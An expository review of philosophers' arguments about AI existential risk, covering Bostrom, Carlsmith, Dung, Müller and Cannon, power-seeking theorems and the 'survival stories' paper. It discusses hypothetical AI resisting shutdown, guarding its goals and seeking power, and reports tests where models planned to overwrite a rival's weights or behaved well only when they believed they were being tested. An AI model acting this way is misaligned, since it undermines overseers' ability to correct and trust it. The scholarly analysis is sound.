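# Academic philosophers' reconstructions of the AI existential risk argument

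## The argument philosophers set out to reconstruct

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) names the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those who have voiced significant concern about this risk, and notes that the British prime minister convened an international summit on it in 2023. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks so much official attention should rest on a correspondingly strong argument, and doubts that it does.

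Leonard Dung, a philosopher now at Ruhr University Bochum, complained in 2024 that the case for AI existential risk appeared mostly in blog posts, internet forums and think-tank reports, with no canonical, detailed statement. Readers therefore could not judge how strong it was. Critics had no clear target and little professional reason to write careful objections to a forum post, so he thought the criticism was mostly poor. He offered his own five-premise argument for human disempowerment by 2100 to give critics a specific argument to address.

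Philosophers reconstruct an informal argument by rewriting it as a list of premises and a conclusion, with the key terms defined. The reconstructed argument should be valid, meaning that if every premise is true, the conclusion must be true as well. Someone who rejects the conclusion then has to say which premise is false. A reconstruction can also expose an equivocation, where a word changes its meaning partway through the argument. For example, it would be an equivocation to argue that rivers have good places to keep money because rivers have banks and banks are good places to keep money. One of the main objections to the AI argument is that it equivocates in a subtler way on the word "intelligence".

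### Bostrom's two theses

The informal argument owes most to Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave two reasons not to count on such an AI being wise, or even decent, and he elaborated them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

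The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, and holds that nearly every point on it is a possible agent. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from "rationality" because some philosophers think a fully rational agent must also respond to moral reasons. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places him with David Hume, who held that instrumental reason can serve any end, and against Derek Parfit and Peter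 Singer, who hoped that moral insight might grow out of the capacity to reason.

Bostrom's other reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some means serve a wide range of final goals. An agent can do more for its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed, since its future self would then work for something else. Greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources would help with almost any goal. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, whatever their final goals are.

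His stock example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible shows how the theses combine. Orthogonality implies that its intelligence won't necessarily lead it to see this goal as silly and drop it. Instrumental convergence implies that it has reason to gather matter and energy without limit and to remove anyone who might switch it off. It could harm people without hating them, because they might get in its way and are made of atoms it could use. It may even cooperate with them for years, as long as cooperating yields more paperclips.

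### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Bostrom's two theses describe what a superintelligence might be like. They leave out whether anyone will build one, why people would switch it on, and whether they could correct the mistake afterwards. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, filled in those steps. The report, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (scientific research, say, or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

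1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do serious damage, on the order of a trillion dollars or more in total.
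5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the probabilities. The total falls quickly as steps are added, so a reader who gave each of the six steps an 80 percent chance would end up at about 26 percent. Carlsmith's own total was roughly 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He calls the estimate highly unstable and says his main aim was a more productive debate. The steps do seem more useful for this than the total, because two people who both arrive at 10 percent may disagree about nearly every step.

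### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, went the other way and compressed the argument to two premises. Writing in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, they put it roughly like this:

- The singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: an agent can combine any degree of intelligence with any goals whatever.
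- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk to humanity.

The premises no longer include instrumental convergence. Strictly, the argument needs another premise to replace it, because an uncontrolled machine with an arbitrary goal is dangerous only if pursuing that goal would hurt people. Müller and Cannon raise a different objection. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

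They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, starting with general intelligence. Humans can step back from their goals, decide that some are not worth having, and act on that decision. An intellect far beyond ours in nearly every domain should be able to do this too, so general intelligence could not be paired with just any goal, and the orthogonality thesis looks false.

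Go programs, which have only instrumental intelligence, already play far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game and work out, for example, that bribing the opponent is easier than beating her. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can arrive at "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" could not also arrive at "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find the line between the two thoughts arbitrary, and conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both general enough to create the risk and narrow enough to exclude ethics. They do grant that purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

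### Can a machine know better and not care?

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any kind of reasoning, including reasoning about goals, that does not serve some goal.

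Häggström's main argument, applied to the Go program, supposes that something prompts the program to consider whether winning at Go is the best goal to have. The program needs a standard for comparing goals. Because it has not changed its goal yet, its standard is still the number of games won, and by that standard giving up Go is nearly always a bad idea. The program can consider the proposition that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the proposition is false whenever killing everyone would lead to more wins, and a more intelligent machine should be less likely to believe false things. He compares believing the proposition to believing that the moon is made of green cheese.

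Häggström admits that an AI might sensibly rewrite its own goal in some cases, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy everything it values unless it does. He makes a larger concession about ethics. He agrees that most of his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the Tall Order would deny. He replies that nobody can be certain the Tall Order is true, so some risk remains, but this would hold even if the risk were one in a billion. He bases his own estimate of the risk, about 10 percent over the next hundred years, on arguments he makes elsewhere.

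In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Dung argues that being good at moral reasoning is different from being moved by its results. A superintelligence might give the best available answer to every question about what it ought to do without those answers affecting its goals. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, so it allows for a machine that understands ethics well. In a plain-language summary of the article, Dung uses a football example to show why an agent would have a reason to preserve its goals. A player who wants their team to win has a reason not to let that goal change, because they might then end up playing for the other side.

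Moral internalists would deny that the gap between judgment and motive can exist, because they hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 41 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 percent towards moral realism. He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine said "killing is wrong" and then killed everybody, a strict internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgment. That may be correct, but it would not make the machine any less dangerous.

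Humans remain an awkward case because they seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we never revise. This is not very convincing, because people have starved themselves for a cause, and even if their drive to eat survived, it did not govern their behavior. His other suggestion, that AI may differ from us, is better. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results over others, engineers can choose almost any reward and still get a highly skilled system. Some video-game agents have learned to move in circles forever because circling happened to score points.

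The replies largely succeed against the charge of equivocation. In both premises, "intelligence" can mean wide-ranging skill at achieving goals, and that skill can include a thorough knowledge of ethics. Müller and Cannon anticipated a reply like this and objected that a premise about missing moral motivation would make orthogonality unnecessary. But if orthogonality is a thesis about final goals, as Bostrom wrote it, it already includes the claim that moral motivation can be absent.

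The replies do not show that dangerous goals are *likely*. Both men begin with an agent that has a fixed final goal and argue that it would normally keep it. They leave aside whether training tends to produce such agents, and with which goals. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses advocates of inferring that hostile AI is probable from the claim that it is possible, and Bostrom himself limits the thesis, in a footnote, to what is logically possible. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other, in which case very capable systems might turn out decent by default. Dung argues that this still confuses moral ability with moral goals, but he leaves open whether a superintelligence could gain its broad competence from training on an arbitrary reward.

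The dispute continues. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values outright. It argues that evolution built values into intelligence from the start, because an organism's needs, above all survival, shape what it learns. Even if this is also true of machines, it is not obviously good news, since a machine that valued its own survival is close to what Bostrom was worried about.

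### Two arguments that often travel together

In 2024 Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini published a review, *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, which Rutgers describes as a survey of two major arguments that philosophers have put forward. One is the problem of power-seeking, which is also the subject of Carlsmith's report. The argument is that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals, they might obtain it, and people might deploy them anyway.

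The other is the singularity hypothesis, on which human-level AI sets off rapid progress that ends in systems far more capable than any person. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic reasoning in 1965, and Chalmers later developed it at length in *The Singularity*. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses us at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The two arguments can reinforce each other, since power-seeking by such a system would be especially hard to stop, but either can fail without the other failing.

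If self-improvement would hit diminishing returns and no intelligence explosion is coming, any argument that depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly is weaker. Most of Carlsmith's argument would survive, since he says he puts less weight than some other writers on very rapid progress, recursive self-improvement and a single dominant actor. His argument would suffer far more if AI systems would not seek dangerous amounts of power, but this would not affect Good's prediction about the speed of progress. Thorstad has attacked both arguments in separate papers, with different objections to each.

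Critics of the power-seeking argument also target different premises. Thorstad points out that some deny that anyone will build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070, while others question whether the kind of disempowerment the argument describes would be catastrophic. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other.

Müller and Cannon targeted the argument that combines the singularity claim with the orthogonality thesis, and their dilemma relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. By that definition, a superintelligence exceeds us in virtually every domain, so it must exceed us in ethics too. Carlsmith's systems need only outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, which a machine could do while being mediocre at moral philosophy. A capable planner might still reconsider its goals, but Carlsmith's definition doesn't imply that it would.

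## Leonard Dung's five-premise argument for human disempowerment by 2100

Carlsmith's argument ends in a probability. Dung set out to argue for something stronger, that AI *will* disempower humanity, and arranged his premises so that the conclusion follows if all of them are true. In plain words:

- **P1.** By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
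- **P2.** If humanity can build such AI by 2100, someone will.
- **P3.** If someone builds such AI, at least some of it will be misaligned.
- **P4.** If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
- **P5.** If capable, misaligned AI tries to disempower humanity, it will succeed by 2100.
- **Conclusion.** AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. This includes extinction, but also a position like that of chimpanzees today, whose survival and way of life depend on human wishes they can barely influence. Dung thinks extinction is the likelier outcome. Killing everyone would be a simple way for an AI to stop people from interfering, and he finds it hard to see why an AI that did not need human labor would keep people alive.

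Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense, meaning that an AI capable of disempowering humanity would succeed if it tried. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating Dung at chess in this sense, because he would win if he tried, even though he might choose to lose. If "capable" required only a real chance of success, the argument would show only that AI might disempower humanity.

The strong definition makes P5 nearly a tautology, because an AI that would succeed if it tried, and does try, succeeds. P5 could fail only on timing, for example if an AI built in 2098 needed until 2103 to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument has a separate step in which power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone. Dung's argument has no such step, so the question of how an AI would overcome eight billion people, who can cut its power and may have other AI on their side, falls under P1.

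### Can anyone build it, and will they?

Dung expects that many AI systems superior to humans in a few fields that confer power, such as hacking, military strategy and persuasion, could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He reasons that humans came to control other mammals through superior cognition, and that machines would have further advantages. Their signals travel orders of magnitude faster than those in neurons, and they do not tire. A developer with enough computing power to train such a system would probably have enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies. People might also give such systems control of infrastructure or weapons for efficiency.

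That is most of his case that such AI would win. The rest of his defense of P1 is about whether anyone could build it by 2100, and his main evidence is scaling. Language models have become steadily better at predicting text as developers gave them more parameters, data and computing power, and new abilities have appeared along the way. Dung uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. He concedes that a nuclear war or a similar collapse could end this progress.

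Critics reply that language models lack something that more scale will not supply, perhaps a causal model of the world, a body, or the ability to learn from a few examples. Dung answers that current models already have some version of these abilities, and that critics should say exactly what is missing and why it would not emerge. His demand is fair, and AI has advanced a great deal since he made it, when GPT-4 was a leading model. But his answer only addresses people who doubt that human-level AI is coming. Someone could expect human-level AI by 2040 and still reject P1 because they think humans with their own AI systems would defeat any AI that tried to disempower them.

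According to P2, people will build such AI if they can. It would be enormously profitable and militarily useful, and Dung thinks a great many people will eventually be able to build it, only one of whom has to be reckless enough to do so. Computing power gets cheaper and algorithms are hard to keep secret, so once one leading laboratory can build it, other companies, governments and at some point ordinary citizens will be able to as well.

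Dung finds little reassurance in the objection that countries have already restrained themselves with nuclear weapons. Countries have used these weapons, have come close to using them again several times, and have kept acquiring them despite treaties. A ban on AI would also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, which require large, visible projects, contribute little to economic growth and are obviously dangerous. His reply is weaker while the most capable AI requires huge data centers, which inspectors could find.

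Another hope is that a failed takeover attempt by a weaker AI would frighten people into stopping. Dung replies that the incentives would remain, and that an AI clever enough to do massive damage might also be clever enough to wait until it could win.

### Twenty developers, one failure

P3 is the claim that some of this AI will be misaligned. Developers have to specify the right goal, which is hard because people care about so many things that any explicit list will leave something out. They also have to ensure that the AI keeps pursuing that goal in situations unlike those in training. Developers already misspecify goals for simple systems. Thorstad mentions an agent whose designers rewarded it for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

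Engineers usually fix such failures by trial and error. Dung argues they could not do so with an AI capable of disempowering humanity, because it might behave well until it was ready to act, and afterwards nobody could correct it. The best objection is that engineers could practice on weaker systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones. An early aligned AI might then help to align later systems or stop the misaligned ones. Dung allows that this could happen, but only if alignment is fairly easy, the lessons carry over very well, the first developer is responsible, and its AI can hold off everyone else's. He thinks that combination is relatively unlikely.

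The number of developers greatly affects the chance that at least one system is misaligned. Suppose 20 developers build such AI, and each has a 95 percent chance of aligning it, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance that at least one system is misaligned. For all 20 to have a 95 percent chance of succeeding together, each developer would need a success rate of about 99.7 percent.

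"Whatever happens to the others" assumes that each developer's chance of success is independent, which is doubtful. Developers copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same text. If they all used one method that worked either for everyone or for nobody, the chance that all 20 succeed would be 95 percent again. The real figure probably lies between that and the figure for full independence. Sharing a method is also dangerous, because in the 5 percent of cases where it failed, all 20 systems would be misaligned at once.

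### Would a misaligned AI try?

Dung defines an AI as misaligned if its goals differ at all from the ones its designers want it to have. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. This definition makes P3 easy to accept but P4 harder to defend, since nobody expects the green tea system to overthrow humanity.

Dung's reason for P4 is instrumental convergence. He argues that an AI that optimizes for some final goal will pursue a means to that goal if it meets three conditions:

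1. It believes that it can achieve the means.
2. It believes that achieving the means would be useful.
3. It expects the costs to be relatively low, as measured by its own final goal.

An AI able to disempower humanity would be very smart, so Dung expects it to know that it could win and that winning would give it enormous resources and remove the people most likely to interfere. Humans similarly reduced the number of gorillas because they wanted land, though they never had that reduction as a final goal. Dung thinks the AI would usually give up little by taking over. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would lose only the paperclips it could have made with the resources it used for the takeover.

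The condition about cost is the most open to objection. Dung counts the resources that a takeover would use up, but an AI might also care about the harm. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. P4 therefore requires AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or that values something else enough to outweigh that harm. Thorstad grants that training will produce some misaligned goals, but finds no good argument that it will produce goals as bad as these.

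Dung considers the related objection that people do not usually try to disempower everyone else, although power would be useful to them too. He replies that nobody is currently able to, that some people would if they could, and that the rest care about humanity and so are "aligned" with it. But he admits a deeper problem. Human motives are messy, with no clear line between final and instrumental goals, and odd dispositions can hold a person back, such as a dislike of being the center of attention. If an AI's mind were similarly messy, nobody could cleanly infer that it would seek power on a massive scale.

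Dung has two replies. One is that messy goals would be unpredictable, and that only a small fraction of all logically possible goals involve human wellbeing. This is true, but it is little evidence about which goals a trained system will have. Only a tiny fraction of possible strings of letters are English sentences, but language models still write English because their training selects for it. Thorstad illustrates the point with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values among the four acts would make him a criminal, but the longer list wouldn't make him any more likely to have grown up to be one.

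Dung's other reply is that AI may not be messy, because in standard reinforcement learning the reward function seems to determine the model's final goal. An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues counts against this. They trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When it was put somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Dung cites this work to support P3, where he needs training to instill the wrong goal. He could still say that the agent had a clear final goal, just not the one its designers rewarded, but an agent that wants keys as well as chests already looks a little messy.

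Thorstad expects more capable systems to make fewer such mistakes because they train on much broader data. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model said it would not, on moral grounds. This is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could identify the right answer, which Dung would expect. A system with the goal of disempowering humanity would also have good reason to give that answer.

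Dung adds that if small groups can build such AI, somebody may deliberately make one that attacks humanity, as terrorism or "for fun". This possibility would make his conclusion more likely, but it supports P4 less, because an AI that attacks humanity as its designers intended is aligned by his definition.

### Predicting an agent with random goals

Several authors have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and studied agents that collect rewards as they move between states. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. At least as many of the shuffled versions favor moving towards more options as favor moving towards fewer. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most versions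 favor avoiding it.

Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If engineers replaced the shutdown state with a big enough Dreamland, the same theorem would imply that most shuffled versions favor going there. Perhaps agents would go, in which case the danger has an easy fix. More plausibly, a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, which would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

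In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, however useful one might look to a human. With more acts or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia somewhat favors acts that leave less to chance. If an act has one certain outcome, its value is the value of that outcome under her random desires, which may be very high or very low. If an act has many possible outcomes, its value is an average of theirs, which tends to be less extreme, so the act is less often her best option. The effect can be small. In an illustration with three acts, she picks them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

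In many simple decisions, she also prefers to keep her desires, because if they changed, she would later choose things she doesn't want now. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even this, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are ten prizes in all. If her desires for them are equally random, the first prize is her favorite only one time in ten, so she waits the other nine. Gallow shows that this bias need not amount to seeking power or survival. If the safe option ends the game and a round of Russian roulette leads to further choices for survivors, the bias pushes Sia towards the roulette. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would leave her with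 more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives P4 more support. Tarsney's agent also has random goals, but it cares only about final outcomes, and it has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. If one path offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If that path extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it.

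Real options are rarely so easy to compare. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two paths. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and get one of the other three at random. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the others should take the first path, because it is then certain to avoid the outcome it dreads, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second path, which raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. So neither path offers more power in a sense that would let us predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

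The exception is absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most such agents unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to try for it. P4 is about an AI that would defeat humanity if it tried, which is close to this case, so Dung's strong definition of "capable" helps him here too. It helps less if the AI would still face rival AI systems after defeating humanity. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI will be anything like random, and Gallow notes that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task.

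### From powerful AI to powerless humans

Dung moves quickly from the claim that AI would seek power to the claim that it would seek to disempower humanity. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Bales examines this step by assuming that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asking what humans would lose. Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. Instrumental convergence is about power to do things, which one agent can gain without others losing any. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more, and so can the patients.

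An AI might still want power over people, to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that this requires abilities in a middle range, because a weak AI could not control people and a very strong one might have little use for their work and little to fear from them. Even in that range, trade might serve the AI better than force, since people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. Dung's definition rules out a successful defense, but even a failed one could inflict losses on the AI, and under his own condition about cost, the AI would take those losses into account.

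An AI could also harm people without controlling them, by taking the resources they live on. How much it would take depends on the scope of its goals. Bales compares a trading system that has to advise on one stock within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, forever, by any means. Only the second has much reason to take everything. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI is vastly more capable than humans and has unlimited goals like this, but considers the existing arguments for both conditions speculative.

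In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. Bales counts this as a form of disempowerment, because humans have no say in the broad course of civilization. Dung's definition may not cover it, since people on Earth could still determine their own future.

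## Arguing from how humanity might survive, and what the numbers show

Dung and Carlsmith start from a disaster and ask what would have to happen first. Three philosophers, Herman Cappelen and Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and John Hawthorne of the University of Southern California, start from the other end. They suppose that humanity is still here in a few thousand years, and ask how it managed that. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025, begin with an argument that has only two premises:

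1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If humanity survives, at least one of these premises is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways humanity could survive, which they call survival stories. In the first two, premise 1 is false, and in the other two, premise 2 is false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
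- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes what the three call mere loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

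Cappelen and colleagues note that denying any of Dung's premises also produces a survival story. Successful oversight, for example, would make P1 false, because Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense.

Turning the argument around is meant to shift the burden of proof. A critic of Carlsmith or Dung can call each step speculative without offering an alternative. When asked how humanity will survive, the same critic has to give a story, and the available stories turn out to be speculative too. This works against anyone who is confident that humanity will survive, but it has less force against someone who merely thinks nobody has shown that it won't, since that person hasn't committed to a story.

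### The two plateaus

A technical plateau requires a barrier to AI progress that lasts for thousands of years. One reason to expect such a barrier is that intelligence may be a bundle of abilities rather than a single quantity, in which case the idea of an endless series of ever more intelligent machines may make no sense. Cappelen and colleagues reply, as Dung does, that the danger does not require superintelligence. Millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be enough. Doubts about scaling, including the worry that developers will run out of human text to train models on, matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

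A ban would have to last just as long. Governments could ban only AI above some level of ability, but that level would be hard to define precisely. Clearer bans, such as on all machine learning or all programming languages, would be drastic. Few people agree that AI is an existential threat, and the incentives behind Dung's P2 would also work against a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could overcome these obstacles if AI had clearly caused it and no simple fix would have prevented it. The Hindenburg disaster, for instance, ended the airship business. But small accidents are unlikely to produce a ban. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year, and cars are still legal. A large accident might produce one, but is less likely to happen.

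Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety work has a hidden drawback, because it may prevent an accident that would have frightened people into stopping AI development. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city is still standing, nobody bans anything, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using any accident or near miss to push for a ban. They also see a reason to prefer making companies liable for accidents over licensing their products in advance, since licensing would prevent more accidents.

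In their replies to commentators, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that none of this supports causing accidents. They also doubt a proposal by Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred to use the unrest that rapid automation would cause. Such unrest, they argue, has usually delayed the adoption of machines without stopping it, with exceptions such as New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own gasoline. Angry workers in one country also have little influence on AI policy in another.

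### Alignment, and whether conflict means destruction

The alignment story asks surprisingly little of AI. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for space and ignored the Earth, would do. Cappelen and colleagues still see four obstacles:

- Companies will build AI workers to help them beat other companies, so the goals of these systems will conflict with those of some people.
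- Even an AI that is indifferent to humans will compete with them for resources and may resist their control.
- Indifferent AI is no use to its makers. If a laboratory's system flew off into space, the engineers would go back to work and build one they could exploit.
- The best-known alignment method, in which people choose the better of two answers and engineers adjust the model accordingly, leaves the main problems unsolved.

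In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states also have long-term goals, favor some people over others and come into conflict. Anyone who argued that states will destroy humanity would have to supply a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them. Svarc finds no such mechanism for AI in the survival-stories paper.

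Svarc argues that instrumental convergence does not show that AI would destroy humanity. His reason is much the same as Thorstad's against P4, that an AI could want some power without pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Cappelen and colleagues would need the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI would do best by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity. On indifferent AI, Svarc replies that if developers have reasons to avoid building AI that ignores people, they have much stronger reasons to avoid building AI that wants to destroy them.

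In reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point about states but see two differences. First, states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and humans may have no way to deter a superintelligence. Second, the time frame is thousands of years, and states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe themselves in that time.

The reply about deterrence explains why an AI could get away with destroying humanity, but Svarc had asked why it would want to. They come closer to answering that when they suggest that AI may exist in hostile conditions, with developers constantly replacing it and frustrating its goals, which would make a desire for self-preservation more dangerous. But those conditions depend on how people treat AI, and they themselves recommend treating it as a partner and giving it rights.

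Svarc also objected to the evidence, pointing out that in one of the cited examples of a model learning the wrong goal, a language model merely asked a needless question before doing a sum. Cappelen and colleagues have a stronger reply to this objection. They cite newer tests in which one model planned to overwrite a competitor's weights with its own, and another behaved as its trainers wanted only when it judged that it was in the test environment. These findings suggest that alignment is unsolved, but they are far from establishing a mechanism by which AI could destroy humanity.

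### Oversight for thousands of years

Every safety measure depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years. If the chance of destruction is 1 in 1,000 each year, independently of other years, the chance of surviving 3,000 years is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. For a 95 percent chance of surviving that long, the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

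That calculation assumes that the risk stays level. If it started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every century, the total chance of destruction would never go much above 18 percent, however long humanity lasted. AI could help reduce the risk by doing safety research. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety will not always keep up with danger, so new abilities will sometimes arrive before anyone can control them, and enough of these periods would be fatal. They also expect developers to respond to a perfectly safe system by building a more powerful one. Both points are plausible, but destruction becomes nearly certain only if the dangerous periods keep coming and do not become much less dangerous. There is little evidence either way about whether that will happen over many centuries of technological change.

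### Multiplying the failures

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them. AI destroys humanity only if it gets through every layer. To find P(doom), the probability that it does, they multiply four numbers:

- the chance that technical plateau fails
- the chance that cultural plateau fails, given that technical plateau has failed
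- the chance that alignment fails, given that both plateaus have failed
- the chance that oversight fails, given that the other three have failed

They work through five imaginary people. The middle columns show each story's chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
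| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The alignment fan's figure, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

The version that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne published repeats two small errors from the preprint, neither of which affects the argument. They describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance, and put the resulting P(doom) at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32 percent. They also write that the strong optimist rates the chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that factor applies to the chance of destruction. The optimist's and pessimist's chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.39 percent, which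 differ by a factor of about 2.9.

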